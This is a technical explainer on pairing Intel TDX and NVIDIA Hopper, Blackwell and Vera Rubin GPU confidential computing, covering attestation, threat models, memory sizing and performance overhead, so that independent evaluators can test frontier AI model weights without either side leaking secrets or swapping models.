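# Attesting GPU and CPU confidential computing together for AI model evaluation

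## Who must prove what before the weights are loaded

Confidential computing is a set of processor features that protect data while a program is using it. Disk encryption covers stored data and network encryption covers data in transit, but a program has to decrypt its data before it can compute with them, and whoever administers the machine can then normally read them from memory. Confidential computing runs the program inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose code and data the rest of the machine should be unable to read or change. Intel and AMD build TEEs into their server processors (CPUs). NVIDIA added confidential computing to its Hopper GPUs, the chips that do the heavy arithmetic for large AI models, and kept it in the newer Blackwell generation (Nertney and Mandakolathur, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, NVIDIA white paper, 2025).

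Outside evaluators test AI models for dangerous abilities and for misbehaviour that the developer may have missed. A model is stored as a very large file of weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Anyone who copies that file can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copy. Developers therefore tend to keep the file to themselves and let evaluators send questions to a service, so evaluators must trust the developer about which model answered. Confidential computing would let the two sides run the test on a third machine. The developer sends encrypted weights, the evaluator sends an encrypted test, and each withholds its decryption key until it has seen evidence about the code that will handle the weights and the test.

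The matter is pressing in 2026 because outside scrutiny is shifting from voluntary to mandatory. From 2028 the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The audit covers compliance with the Act's safety-framework duties but doesn't test the weights, and the developer may insist on on-premise review and forbid copying. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators with employee-level access and that Sam Altman matched the pledge for OpenAI on September 12. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16, but Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI may still withhold information from one of its four assessors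 over "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". Attested hardware could weaken the security and IP grounds for a refusal, but it doesn't affect other limits on access, such as which employees an assessor may interview.

### Three roles and one machine

The example used throughout is a developer with a model of about one trillion parameters and an evaluator with a secret test set. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up about a terabyte, which is too much for one GPU. The model will therefore run on eight GPUs attached to a single confidential virtual machine (confidential VM), in a data centre that neither side fully trusts. The company that runs the data centre, the host operator, owns the servers and installs the hypervisor, the software that creates virtual machines and divides the hardware among them. Its technicians could also physically tamper with the servers.

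The developer mainly fears a leak of the weights. The host operator could try to read them from memory or by tapping the cables. The evaluator could also leak them, because its test program will run alongside the weights and, if nobody checked it, could write them out disguised as results.

The evaluator has more to worry about:

- **Leaked test questions.** A developer that sees the questions can train on them, after which a good score means very little.
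- **A substituted model.** The developer could load a tamer model than the one it sells or uses internally.
- **Altered results.** Somebody could edit the answers or the score on the way out.

The host operator has less at stake. It wants to be able to show afterwards that it could not have taken the weights, and it does not want a guest to break its equipment. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that NVIDIA works with cloud providers to stop a malicious tenant from leaving a GPU unusable for the next tenant.

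Sometimes the developer runs the host itself. No outsider then controls the hypervisor, which protects the developer, but the evaluator is worse off because the party with the strongest motive to read the questions administers the machine. NVIDIA's documentation lists roughly this kind of deployment for AI labs on dedicated hosts, where the lab controls the host and the whole software stack, and its host software and administrators remain trusted. That suits a lab protecting its weights from the company that rents it the hosts. An evaluator who doubts the lab needs a tighter trust boundary around the confidential VM, one that excludes the host's administrators no matter who employs them.

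### What the boundary keeps out

A confidential VM is a virtual machine that the processor isolates from the hypervisor, which in an ordinary cloud can read any VM's memory. The processor uses Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) or AMD's SEV-SNP to encrypt the confidential VM's memory and check every attempt to access it.

Designers of TEEs assume a strong attacker. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (Wang and Oswald, 2024) describes this attacker for SGX, an older Intel TEE that protects part of a single program. The attacker controls the hypervisor, BIOS and operating system, and manages memory mapping, devices and scheduling. It can run any privileged instruction and can start, pause or destroy the protected program at will. A confidential VM faces much the same attacker but encloses a whole guest operating system, so ordinary software can run inside it without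 being split into trusted and untrusted parts.

The wider boundary enlarges the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware, firmware and software that must behave correctly for the guarantee to hold. A flaw in any part of it endangers the whole, and a guest operating system adds a great deal of code. Wang and Oswald warn against ranking two designs by the size of this base alone, but for the developer and the evaluator, it is the list of things that somebody has to check or take on trust.

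### From a hash to a decision

Isolation alone can't reassure a remote party, because a confidential VM running the agreed test program looks the same over the network as an ordinary VM running a program that copies the weights. Attestation lets the remote party tell them apart.

It starts with a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash of a piece of code or configuration that the hardware records. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fixed-length value, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same value. Suppose that the approved file contains only the word "hello". With SHA-256, a common hash function, the comparison goes like this (the table shows the first 16 of 64 digits):

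| File on the machine | Measurement | Reference value | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| hello | 2cf24dba5fb0a30e | 2cf24dba5fb0a30e | match |
| Hello | 185f8db32271fe25 | 2cf24dba5fb0a30e | no match |

Capitalizing one letter in a file changes its entire hash. The mismatch doesn't show what changed or whether the change matters, so a harmless update and a planted backdoor fail the check in the same way. A match shows only that the machine has the approved file, including any bugs in it.

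Reference values are the hashes that a checker accepts as good. NVIDIA publishes them for its GPU firmware and drivers in signed files called Reference Integrity Manifests (RIMs). No chip maker can publish them for the software inside the confidential VM, because the developer and the evaluator choose it. They have to agree on an image, inspect it and compute the expected hashes themselves.

The hardware puts its measurements in an attestation report, which Intel calls a quote, and signs the report with a key. A chain of certificates links that key to one controlled by the chip maker (Intel, AMD or NVIDIA). The report crosses the host operator's network, but the operator cannot alter it without invalidating the signature.

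The host operator could still boot the agreed software on Monday, save the attestation report, install something else on Tuesday and then send Monday's report to the developer. Its signature would be valid and every hash would match. To prevent this, the checker first sends a nonce, a fresh random value, and accepts only a signed report that contains it. This shows that the hardware made the report after the request, though the measurements in it may describe an earlier state, typically from when the machine started.

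The verifier checks the signature, the nonce and the hashes, and reports the result. The relying party acts on that result. In the example, the relying parties are the developer, who will release the key to the weights, and the evaluator, who will release the key to the test set. Each can run its own verifier or use someone else's, but if it uses someone else's, it must also trust the operator.

Nertney and Mandakolathur recommend that the host check its hardware before it starts any virtual machines, and that the user attest the confidential VM again afterwards. The developer and the evaluator can rely only on their own check, because they don't trust the host.

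### Why the CPU's report is not enough

It would be a mistake for the developer to release the key based on the CPU's report alone, even if the report shows that the processor is genuine, its firmware is current and the confidential VM started from exactly the agreed image.

During the evaluation, the weights sit in GPU memory and the GPU computes on them in plaintext. On Hopper, that memory is unencrypted even in confidential mode, which protects it with hardware barriers that block access from outside. With the mode off, those barriers are down and the hypervisor can read GPU memory as it can on any ordinary server. The CPU's launch measurement would be the same whether confidential mode was on or off.

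The host also controls the link to the GPUs. They sit on PCI Express (PCIe), the bus that connects a processor to its devices, and the hypervisor determines which device appears inside which VM. It could attach a real NVIDIA GPU with confidential mode off or with vulnerable old firmware. It could attach one in developer-tools mode, which leaves encryption on but exposes performance counters from which an observer might infer what the chip is doing. It could also present software that imitates a GPU.

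Encrypting the traffic does not protect the weights if the GPU is an impostor. In the common arrangement, data pass between the VM and the GPU through a bounce buffer, a stretch of shared memory that the host can read, so the two ends encrypt whatever they put there. They get their keys from an exchange between the NVIDIA driver inside the VM and the firmware on the GPU. Only evidence from the GPU itself can rule out an exchange with an impostor, which would let the attacker decrypt the weights.

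The GPU's report is not enough on its own, because the driver and the keys it has agreed with the GPU are in the VM's memory. In an ordinary VM, the host operator could read those keys, or read the weights directly as they pass through to the GPU. Wang and Oswald observe that most GPU TEEs depend on a CPU TEE to protect the driver from the host.

The verifier has to appraise the CPU's report and the reports from all eight GPUs together, which is called composite attestation. Even if every report is good, the GPU reports could come from eight well-configured GPUs in one server while the weights go to eight GPUs in another. To rule this out, the verifier also needs binding, which is cryptographic proof that the separate reports come from connected parts of one system.

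For the trillion-parameter model, the claims and the evidence for them line up as follows.

| Claim | Who needs to see it shown | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The confidential VM started from the agreed code | Developer and evaluator | CPU attestation report |
| All eight GPUs are genuine, current and in a confidential mode | Developer and evaluator | A report from each GPU |
| The reports describe one connected system | Developer and evaluator | Binding |
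| The loaded weights are the ones the developer named | Evaluator | A hash of the weights, computed by the agreed code |
| The results are what the agreed code produced | Evaluator, developer and anyone who reads the findings | A signature made inside the confidential VM |

The hardware makers' signatures directly cover the claims in the first two rows. They don't directly cover the claim about the weights, because the chips handle the weights as ordinary data. Agreed code can hash the weights and show that they are identical to a file the developer committed to beforehand. No report from this machine can show whether the developer's customers get answers from that same file, because that depends on what the developer does elsewhere.

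### What NVIDIA defends against

A valid report is worth only as much as the protections it vouches for. Nertney and Mandakolathur give three goals for NVIDIA's design: the host must not be able to read the code and data in the VM, it must not be able to alter them, and interposers on buses such as PCIe and DDR memory must not leak them. (An interposer is a probe that somebody fits between a chip and its socket or slot to record the signals.) The white paper counts these attacks as in scope:

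- software attacks;
- basic physical attacks;
- software rollback, in which the attacker reinstalls an old version with known flaws;
- cryptographic attacks;
- rollback and replay of data.

To block indirect access, confidential mode turns off the GPU's performance counters and hardware debugging port, and gives the server's remote-management controller little information beyond the card's health. The CPU maker is responsible for protecting DDR memory, so NVIDIA's promise about interposers depends in part on Intel or AMD.

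The white paper excludes "denial of service attacks" and "sophisticated physical attacks" from its scope. The first exclusion is hard to avoid, since a host operator can always cut the network or power. Denial of service should not expose the developer's secrets, because the hypervisor cannot access the keys and they are lost when the VM shuts down or the GPU resets. It is a greater concern for the evaluator, because a host operator that is also the developer could stop an evaluation it expected to go badly, and the attestation reports would not show why.

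The exclusion of sophisticated physical attacks is vaguer. The white paper gives interposers on the buses as an example of a basic attack but does not define a sophisticated one. Opening the GPU package to reach the unencrypted memory inside presumably counts as sophisticated. The exclusion matters more here than for most cloud customers, because a frontier model's weights could justify an expensive laboratory attack and the host operator can work on its own machine in private for as long as it likes. Published attacks on CPU and GPU hardware are relevant to where the line between basic and sophisticated attacks falls in practice.

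A developer and an evaluator who distrust each other and the data centre can still use this machine if both are willing to trust NVIDIA and either Intel or AMD. According to Wang and Oswald, a TEE's security depends on trust in its manufacturer and is hard to analyse or prove rigorously. NVIDIA's part is also proprietary, and *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2026 security study of the system, describes it as "difficult to inspect". Cryptographic methods such as homomorphic encryption compute on data without decrypting it and so need no trusted chip, but TEEs are faster and easier to deploy.

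## Choosing the GPU generation and confidential mode

The developer and the evaluator in the running example need eight GPUs in one confidential VM, and only some of NVIDIA's confidential modes allow that. These modes are available today on Hopper GPUs (the H100 and H200) and Blackwell GPUs (the B200, B300 and RTX PRO 6000). NVIDIA has also announced confidential computing for the next generation, Rubin, which it sells as a rack called the Vera Rubin NVL72. In the Hopper and Blackwell modes, the hypervisor assigns whole physical GPUs to one VM, which is called pass-through. The modes differ in how many GPUs the VM can have and which connections the hardware encrypts.

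The first table follows Nertney and Mandakolathur and the August 2025 release notes from NVIDIA (2025). For Vera Rubin, it relies on NVIDIA's product page and a VentureBeat report, which are much less detailed.

| Mode | GPUs per confidential VM | CPU to GPU (PCIe) | GPU to GPU (NVLink) | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single GPU | 1 | Encrypted | Not used | Unencrypted |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe | 8 | Encrypted | Unencrypted | Unencrypted |
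| Blackwell RTX PRO 6000, single GPU | 1 | Encrypted | Not used | Encrypted |
| Blackwell B200 or B300, single GPU | 1 | Encrypted | Not used | Disputed |
| Blackwell B200 or B300, multi-GPU | Up to 8 | Encrypted | Encrypted | Disputed |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 in one security domain | Encrypted | Encrypted | "Protected", method not given |

The second table shows what each mode needs and whether anyone can use it yet.

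| Mode | CPUs | Firmware and driver | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single GPU | Intel with TDX, AMD with SEV-SNP | HGX firmware 1.8.0 with driver 580.65.06 | In use, including on Azure and Google Cloud |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe | Intel Emerald Rapids or Granite Rapids, AMD Milan or Genoa | Firmware 1.7.0 with driver 570, or 1.8.0 with driver 580.65.06 | Generally available |
| RTX PRO 6000, single GPU | Intel with TDX, AMD with SEV-SNP | GPU firmware 98.02.81.00.01 with driver 580.65.06 | Supported; Google Cloud preview since April 2026 |
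| B200, single GPU | Intel with TDX, AMD with SEV-SNP | HGX firmware 1.2.0 with driver 580.65.06 | Generally available |
| B200 or B300, multi-GPU | Intel with TDX, AMD with SEV-SNP; published tests use Intel | Driver 590 by a user's report, 595.71.05 in published tests | In use |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | NVIDIA Vera | No published minimum | Racks shipping, confidential mode thinly documented |

Anyone ordering a machine should check these versions again. NVIDIA's *Hardware (Host) and Platform Software Requirements* refers readers to a separate compatibility matrix because support changes quickly. According to NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, a GPU in Protected PCIe mode could drop off the bus during boot with firmware 1.6.0, and an owner who installs 1.8.0 cannot go back to 1.7.1 or earlier.

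### Eight Hopper GPUs with unencrypted links

Hopper's ordinary confidential mode gives each VM one GPU. With 80 GB of memory, an H100 can hold a model of perhaps 70 billion parameters at one byte each. A host can run several of these VMs at once, but their GPUs can't exchange data directly, so a larger model can't be split across them.

Protected PCIe gives the VM all eight GPUs in the server and the four NVSwitch chips that route NVLink traffic between the GPUs. The driver and the GPUs still encrypt data that crosses PCIe, but not data that crosses NVLink. NVIDIA explains in its launch announcement that it removed the NVLink encryption to improve performance.

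No other tenant has a device on those links, so a software attacker in another VM cannot reach them. Someone with physical access and a probe can, and the host operator has physical access.

The data such a probe would pick up depends on how the agreed software loads and runs the model. If each GPU receives its share of the weights over PCIe, the NVLink traffic during the test consists of intermediate results derived from the evaluator's questions and the model's answers. The evaluator's secret is then more exposed than the developer's. Some loading software instead sends the weights to one GPU and copies them to the others, which would put the weights on the unencrypted links. The developer should rule this out when the two sides agree on the image.

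Protected PCIe runs only on air-cooled servers with eight GPUs, and it supports only NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs. It cannot replace its encryption keys while the VM is running. Each encrypted message also needs a unique value, and if these values run out, transfers fail and the application crashes. NVIDIA's remedy for both problems is to shut down the VM and start a new one, which requires attesting the machine and loading the weights again.

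### Blackwell's encrypted links

Blackwell has encryption hardware on its NVLink connections. According to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, it runs at or near the full speed of the link. The encryption closes the main gap in Protected PCIe for the developer and the evaluator, because a probe between two GPUs would record only ciphertext.

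Confidential VMs with multiple GPUs and encrypted NVLink reached users some time after NVIDIA described them. Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper of August 2025 describes a confidential VM with up to eight Blackwell GPUs and encrypted NVLink. According to the release notes from the same month, each VM could use only one GPU, a restriction described as temporary. One forum user tried eight, but NVLink did not appear in the VM. The same user later confirmed that eight B200s worked with full NVLink encryption on driver 590.

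The evidence of use is now better than a forum post, though most of it comes from sellers. Corvex (2026), a cloud company, announced in March that it had put confidential computing into production on B200 servers, with Intel TDX and encrypted NVLink. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, version 1.1.0 of its confidential-container software, which runs the same protections in packaged form, added support for the B300 with both single- and multi-GPU pass-through.

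Some developers already use Blackwell to run proprietary models on machines outside their own data centres, which is close to what an outside evaluation needs. IT-Online's *Nvidid, Google Cloud partner on agentic and physical AI* (2026) reports a preview of Google's Gemini models on customers' own Blackwell hardware. NVIDIA lists a similar arrangement between Dell and SpaceXAI that protects model weights on customers' premises. These deployments show that some developers will rely on the hardware's protections for commercial reasons, but none involves an evaluator who suspects the developer.

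Buyers should also check how a software package divides a server's GPUs among VMs. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, which covers the container software, requires the owner to configure every GPU on the host for confidential computing and assign them all to one VM. With this software, an evaluator cannot use four GPUs in an eight-GPU server while someone else uses the other four.

### Vera Rubin

The NVL72 rack connects 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs through NVLink, and NVIDIA describes the whole rack as a single security domain. That would be a large improvement for a model too big for eight GPUs, because its parts could communicate over encrypted NVLink instead of an ordinary network.

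HotHardware reported in August 2026, in *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars*, that NVIDIA had begun to ship Vera Rubin. To use its confidential mode in an evaluation, the two sides would also need a supported combination of firmware and driver, and a documented way to check it. Google's announced Vera Rubin service, A5X, offers bare-metal instances, which give the customer the machine without the cloud company's hypervisor. NVIDIA's confidential bare-metal option is for labs that control their own hosts, so it gives little assurance to an evaluator who doesn't trust the lab.

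Vera Rubin would also reduce the number of hardware vendors to trust from two to one. On a Hopper or Blackwell server with an Intel or AMD processor, NVIDIA and the processor's maker both vouch for the hardware. In the NVL72 rack, NVIDIA makes both the CPU and the GPU, so a flaw or a stolen key at NVIDIA could undermine the evidence for both.

### Whether Blackwell encrypts GPU memory

Hopper leaves its GPU memory unencrypted, but sources disagree about Blackwell. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) state in *Confidential LLM Inference* that the B100, an early Blackwell model, added encryption of its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory inside the GPU's package, but they had no confidential B100 to test. Asad and Grunseid (2026) also describe data as encrypted in the B200's memory in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, but they assumed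 the security guarantee holds and measured only its effect on performance.

NVIDIA's own documents support a narrower claim. The release notes state that the RTX PRO 6000 encrypts traffic to and from its "external video memory DRAM", but the B200 entry has no such statement. Nertney and Mandakolathur mention keys that encrypt "GPU memories", but the passage covers both Hopper and Blackwell. Since Hopper's memory is unencrypted, the passage can't show that the B200's is encrypted.

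A plausible reason for treating the two Blackwell products differently is where their memory sits. The RTX PRO 6000's memory chips are on the circuit board, where a probe can reach their connections. HBM is in the same package as the processor, so an attacker would have to open the package to reach it.

Performance measurements also don't establish whether the newer chips encrypt their memory. Chrapek and colleagues expected memory encryption to slow these chips noticeably, but Asad and Grunseid found almost no slowdown in computation on the B200. Unencrypted memory would explain this result, but so would fast enough encryption hardware. Until NVIDIA states otherwise for the B200 and B300, the developer should assume that the weights are in plaintext in HBM.

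### Fitting a trillion parameters

Mistral Large 4 has a published size of 1.05 trillion parameters and can stand in for the model in the example. Its weights take up 1.05 TB at 8 bits (one byte) per parameter, or about 0.53 TB at 4 bits.

The H100 has 80 GB of memory and the H200 has 141 GB. Asad and Grunseid measured 183 GB of usable memory on each B200, and Supermicro's *Secure AI* lists 288 GB for the B300. At these figures, a server with eight GPUs has 640 GB with H100s, 1,128 GB with H200s, 1,464 GB with B200s and 2,304 GB with B300s.

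| Server | Total GPU memory | Left with 8-bit weights | Left with 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × H100 | 640 GB | Does not fit | 115 GB |
| 8 × H200 | 1,128 GB | 78 GB | 603 GB |
| 8 × B200 | 1,464 GB | 414 GB | 939 GB |
| 8 × B300 | 2,304 GB | 1,254 GB | 1,779 GB |

Confidential mode uses very little GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid found that the driver reserves 700 MB on each B200, or 5.6 GB across the server.

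The space left over matters because the model needs working memory for every conversation it handles. Most of that is the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for each token (a word or part of a word) so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. For a common design, the size per token is

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per value.

Suppose a model has 60 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head size of 128 and one byte per value. These are illustrative numbers, not Mistral's. The cache then needs 122,880 bytes per token, or about 12 GB for a conversation of 100,000 tokens. With 8-bit weights, eight B200s could hold about 33 such conversations at once and eight H200s about 6. Eight H100s with 4-bit weights could hold 9. The real numbers would be lower because the serving software needs memory for other purposes.

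The evaluator should first ask which version of the model customers get. The 4-bit weights fit on the cheapest server and leave plenty of room on the others, but converting a model to 4 bits rounds its weights and can change its behaviour. If customers get the 8-bit version, a 4-bit test gives results for a somewhat different model, and the hash of the tested file won't match the hash of the one in service. Eight B200s or B300s in multi-GPU mode are the practical choice for the 8-bit version. Eight H200s in Protected PCIe are a fallback, but memory is tight and NVLink is unencrypted.

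### When one server is not enough

The 8-bit model could also run on two H100 servers, which have 1,280 GB between them. Each server would then need its own confidential VM, and the two VMs would have to attest to each other as well as to the developer and the evaluator.

The network between the machines would also be slow. AI clusters normally use GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory directly, but NVIDIA lists it as incompatible with confidential computing. Data must instead go from the first GPU to its CPU, across the network to the second CPU, and then to the second GPU, with encryption along the way. Chrapek and colleagues, citing earlier work, report that H100s transfer 3 GB per second in confidential mode and 40 GB per second without it.

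The VMs must also protect the network traffic. Chrapek and colleagues cite an overhead of up to 90% for IPsec, a standard way of encrypting network connections. The slowdown for a whole evaluation is unknown. Asad and Grunseid did not measure transfers between servers. They expect the restriction to ease only when both the GPU and the network card support TDISP, the standard for admitting a device to the VM's trust boundary. For now, a model that needs more than eight B300s is a poor candidate for this kind of test.

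### How much speed confidential mode costs

The most detailed Blackwell measurements come from Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, a company with a commercial interest in low overhead figures. Their design is careful, though. They ran each workload once with confidential computing on and once with it off, using the same disks, model files and GPUs in one server with eight B200s and Intel processors.

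The main test used MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters, on tuned software. It handled 32 requests at a time, each with 1,024 input tokens and 2,048 output tokens. Spread over eight GPUs, the model lost about 3% of its throughput. Two sessions, with five runs on each side of the comparison, gave median losses of 2.8% and 3.6%. On four GPUs, the loss was 1.5%.

Unmodified software performed far worse. Asad and Grunseid ran a small model, Qwen3-8B, on a single B200 using the standard version of SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models. Throughput fell by 34% to 39%, depending on the number of simultaneous requests.

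They trace the losses to two components. One is the cost of each operation that the CPU requests from the GPU. A GPU runs a model as a long series of small programs called kernels, and in confidential mode the command to start each kernel goes through an encrypted channel. Starting one took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45, so the rough rule is

added time per step = number of kernel launches × 12 microseconds.

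Each step produces the next token for every request in progress. With vLLM, another serving program, a step involved about 185 launches. The rule predicts 2.2 milliseconds of extra time for these, and Asad and Grunseid measured 2.28. The rule underestimates the extra time in their synthetic test, where 181 separate launches added 3.7 milliseconds. They advise treating 12 microseconds per launch as a minimum, and they measured about 31 with eight GPUs in the confidential partition.

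Software can avoid most of this slowdown by recording the launches as a CUDA graph, which the CPU submits all at once. In the synthetic test, confidential mode made a step take 2.41 times as long with separate launches but only 1.04 times as long with a graph.

The large loss with stock SGLang has a related cause. After each step, the program copies the new tokens from the GPU back to the CPU. Normally the GPU starts the next step during the copy, but in confidential mode the program has to wait for the copy to finish, which leaves the GPU idle. A modified version of SGLang moves the copying to a separate worker. With this change and full CUDA graphs, a 72-billion-parameter model on one B200 lost a median of 1.2% across ten combinations of input and output length, and 6.5% in the worst case. The standard releases did not include this fix at the time of the study.

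The other component is NVLink encryption. It cut the bandwidth between GPUs by 11% to 18%, and a small write from one GPU to another took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7. For all-reduce, the operation in which GPUs add up their partial results, Asad and Grunseid state a loss of 10%, but the speeds they give (185 and 156 GB per second) work out to about 16%. All-reduce matters most under tensor parallelism, which splits each layer across several GPUs, so they must combine results at every layer. Better software can't remove the encryption, but dividing the model differently can reduce the traffic between GPUs.

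The headline loss of 1% to 3% holds only for particular workloads. Processing the input causes heavy traffic between the GPUs, while producing the output adds comparatively little. When Asad and Grunseid shortened the MiniMax outputs from 2,048 tokens to 256, the loss rose to 14.4%. At 64 or more simultaneous requests, it levelled off at about 5%. With 32,000 tokens of input and 2,048 of output, the loss was indistinguishable from noise, which they put at about two percentage points for a single run.

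NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports similar results for the B300. Its headline claim is that confidential mode delivers up to 98% of normal performance. In tests on a 397-billion-parameter model, performance fell by 1.0% to 7.5% across fourteen combinations of load and input length, with an average loss of about 4%. Only two of the fourteen reached 98%. NVIDIA also switched off a memory option in the baseline, so the losses might have been larger against a fully optimized ordinary server.

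Both teams compared a confidential VM with an ordinary VM. A developer that normally runs its models without virtualization would also incur overhead from the VM itself. Chrapek and colleagues measured that overhead at roughly 2% to 5%, though for models running on CPUs.

Chrapek and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, are the most independent of these groups, though Intel gave them funding and hardware. They rented an H100 on Azure, ran Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters on standard vLLM, and found losses between 4.4% and 7.5%, which shrank as they increased the number of requests and the length of the input. Asad and Grunseid saw much larger losses with stock software on a B200. This may be because newer serving programs rely more on overlapping CPU and GPU work for their speed, and so slow down more when confidential mode prevents it, but neither group tested the reason.

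The ETH Zurich group also ran models entirely on Intel CPUs inside a TEE. Throughput fell by less than 10% on one processor, and TDX's overhead was between 12% and 24% on two. For a small model with few simultaneous requests, this can be cheaper than renting a confidential GPU, and it removes the need to trust NVIDIA. This approach doesn't scale to the model in the example, which is about fifteen times as large as a 70-billion-parameter model that already took more than 200 milliseconds per token on two processors.

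None of these studies tested a trillion-parameter model, and the Blackwell figures come from NVIDIA and a company whose business depends on the technology. The results agree well enough to plan with, but the two sides should run their own short trial with a harmless model of similar size before they book the machine.

### What this means for an evaluation run

A percentage loss of throughput lengthens a run by a slightly larger percentage. A job that takes T hours without confidential mode takes T ÷ (1 − loss) hours with it. For a 100-hour job, the measured losses give these times.

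| Case | Throughput loss | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Eight B200s, tuned, long answers | 3% | 103 hours |
| B300, worst case in NVIDIA's test | 7.5% | 108 hours |
| Eight B200s, tuned, short answers | 14.4% | 117 hours |
| One B200, stock SGLang, worst case | 38.9% | 164 hours |

With stock software, a test planned for four days takes nearly seven, but tuning the software makes the slowdown too small to be a good reason for refusing an evaluation. The tuned version has to be part of the image that both sides inspect, because a later patch would change the measurement.

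The overhead also depends on the type of test. A multiple-choice exam has short answers and falls in the high-overhead range, but it generates so little text that the extra time is small. Agent tests are a bigger concern because the model works through a long task in many turns, and in each turn it may read a long record of its earlier actions and then write a short command. Asad and Grunseid's closest measurements use 32,000 tokens of input and 256 of output. One model that used tensor parallelism lost 14.5%, and a different model that avoided it in the layers that process context lost 1.9%. An actual agent test might lose less, because both measurements had some optimizations turned off and software that keeps the cache between turns would avoid much of the repeated reading.

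Loading the weights is slower in confidential mode, but it happens only once per start. Asad and Grunseid give the encrypted transfer speed as about 10 GB per second in one place and 3.5 in another. Even at the lower speed, sending 1.05 TB through a single connection takes five minutes, and loading eight GPUs in parallel would be faster. Each restart also requires new attestation, and neither Asad and Grunseid nor NVIDIA measured how long that takes. The evaluator may need some restarts anyway, because Asad and Grunseid found that earlier jobs could leave a GPU in a state that slowed the next one. In one case, this made a 2% loss look like 16%.

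Evaluators sometimes train a model further (fine-tune it) to check for abilities it does not show by default. Confidential mode slows fine-tuning more than it slows question answering. Asad and Grunseid found that training steps on eight B200s took 11% to 13% longer in confidential mode at 16-bit precision, and 24% longer for one model at 8-bit precision.

An agent with an eight-hour time limit gets less done in confidential mode, so its score may drop for reasons unrelated to its ability. The evaluator can avoid this by setting the limit in tokens or steps instead of hours.

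## Measuring the confidential virtual machine on the CPU

The machine in the example probably has Intel processors, because the published tests of eight B200s in one confidential VM used them. The host's hypervisor creates the VM, which Intel calls a trust domain. The TDX module, Intel software that runs in a special processor mode between the hypervisor and the VM, takes the measurements because the hypervisor could record false ones.

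### What Intel TDX records

The module keeps five 48-byte registers for each VM. The first, MRTD, covers the VM's initial contents. Intel (2025) specifies how the module fills it. The hypervisor gives the module the VM's first memory pages one at a time, and the module adds each page's address to a running SHA-384 hash. If the hypervisor requests it, the module then adds the page's contents in 256-byte chunks. If the hypervisor skips a page it should have measured, the MRTD will be different. Once the hypervisor finalizes the measurement, it can't add more of these pages.

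On most cloud machines, these first pages contain only the virtual firmware, the VM's equivalent of a PC's BIOS. Two VMs with the same firmware therefore have the same MRTD, even if the rest of their software is different.

The other four registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3, cover what happens next. They start at zero, and software inside the VM can add to them but can't set or reset them. The Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* lists what they normally cover, including the kernel, its command line, the initrd (a small temporary file system used early in start-up) and the ACPI tables (the host's description of the VM's hardware). The exact division depends on how the VM boots, but RTMR0 usually covers the firmware's configuration, RTMR1 the boot loader or kernel, and RTMR2 the command line and initrd, while RTMR3 is usually free for applications.

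Each addition follows the extend rule:

new value = hash(old value, new measurement).

TDX joins the two values end to end and takes the SHA-384 hash of the result. For example, a toy hash might multiply the old value by 7, add the new measurement and keep the last three digits. Suppose the measurements are 214 for the boot loader, 538 for the approved kernel and 907 for the command line, while a changed kernel's measurement is 121.

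| Step | Approved kernel | Changed kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| Add the boot loader | 214 | 214 |
| Add the kernel | 36 | 619 |
| Add the command line | 159 | 240 |

The command line is the same in both columns, but the final values differ because each step builds on the one before. The changed kernel can't avoid being measured, since the boot loader measures it before starting it. It could try to restore the register's expected value afterwards by adding a fake measurement. This is easy with the toy hash, where a fake measurement of 479 turns 240 back into 159, but nobody knows a practical way to find such a value for SHA-384.

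A final value of 240 doesn't show which step went wrong, so the VM also keeps a list of the individual measurements, called an event log. The verifier applies the extend rule to every entry and checks that the result matches the value in the signed report. The verifier doesn't have to trust the log, because an altered log would give a different result.

### Debug mode, report data and the quote

The hypervisor also chooses some of the VM's settings, including whether it runs in debug mode. Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues (2026), in *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, a draft standard from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA engineers, explain that debug mode gives the host access to the VM's processor state and private memory. The setting has its own field, the debug attribute, and isn't included in MRTD, so a verifier that compared only the five registers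 could approve a VM whose memory the host operator can read.

The hypervisor can also attach a service TD without the main VM's approval. A service TD is a helper VM with access to some of the main VM's control data. According to Intel, the only type supported so far handles migration to another machine. The report has a separate hash for these helpers, and the developer and evaluator should reject any helper they didn't agree to.

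The report-data field holds 64 bytes chosen by software inside the VM. The software puts the nonce there, usually with the hash of a public key that the VM has just generated. The developer can then use that public key to encrypt the key that decrypts the weights, so that only this VM can decrypt it. Report data are only as trustworthy as the software that supplied them, so the verifier has to check the registers as well.

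The TDX module first produces a local report, protected by a key that never leaves the processor, so only the same machine can check it. A quoting enclave, a small Intel-signed program outside the VM, then checks the report and signs it as a quote that anyone can verify.

AMD SEV-SNP offers most of the same evidence under different names.

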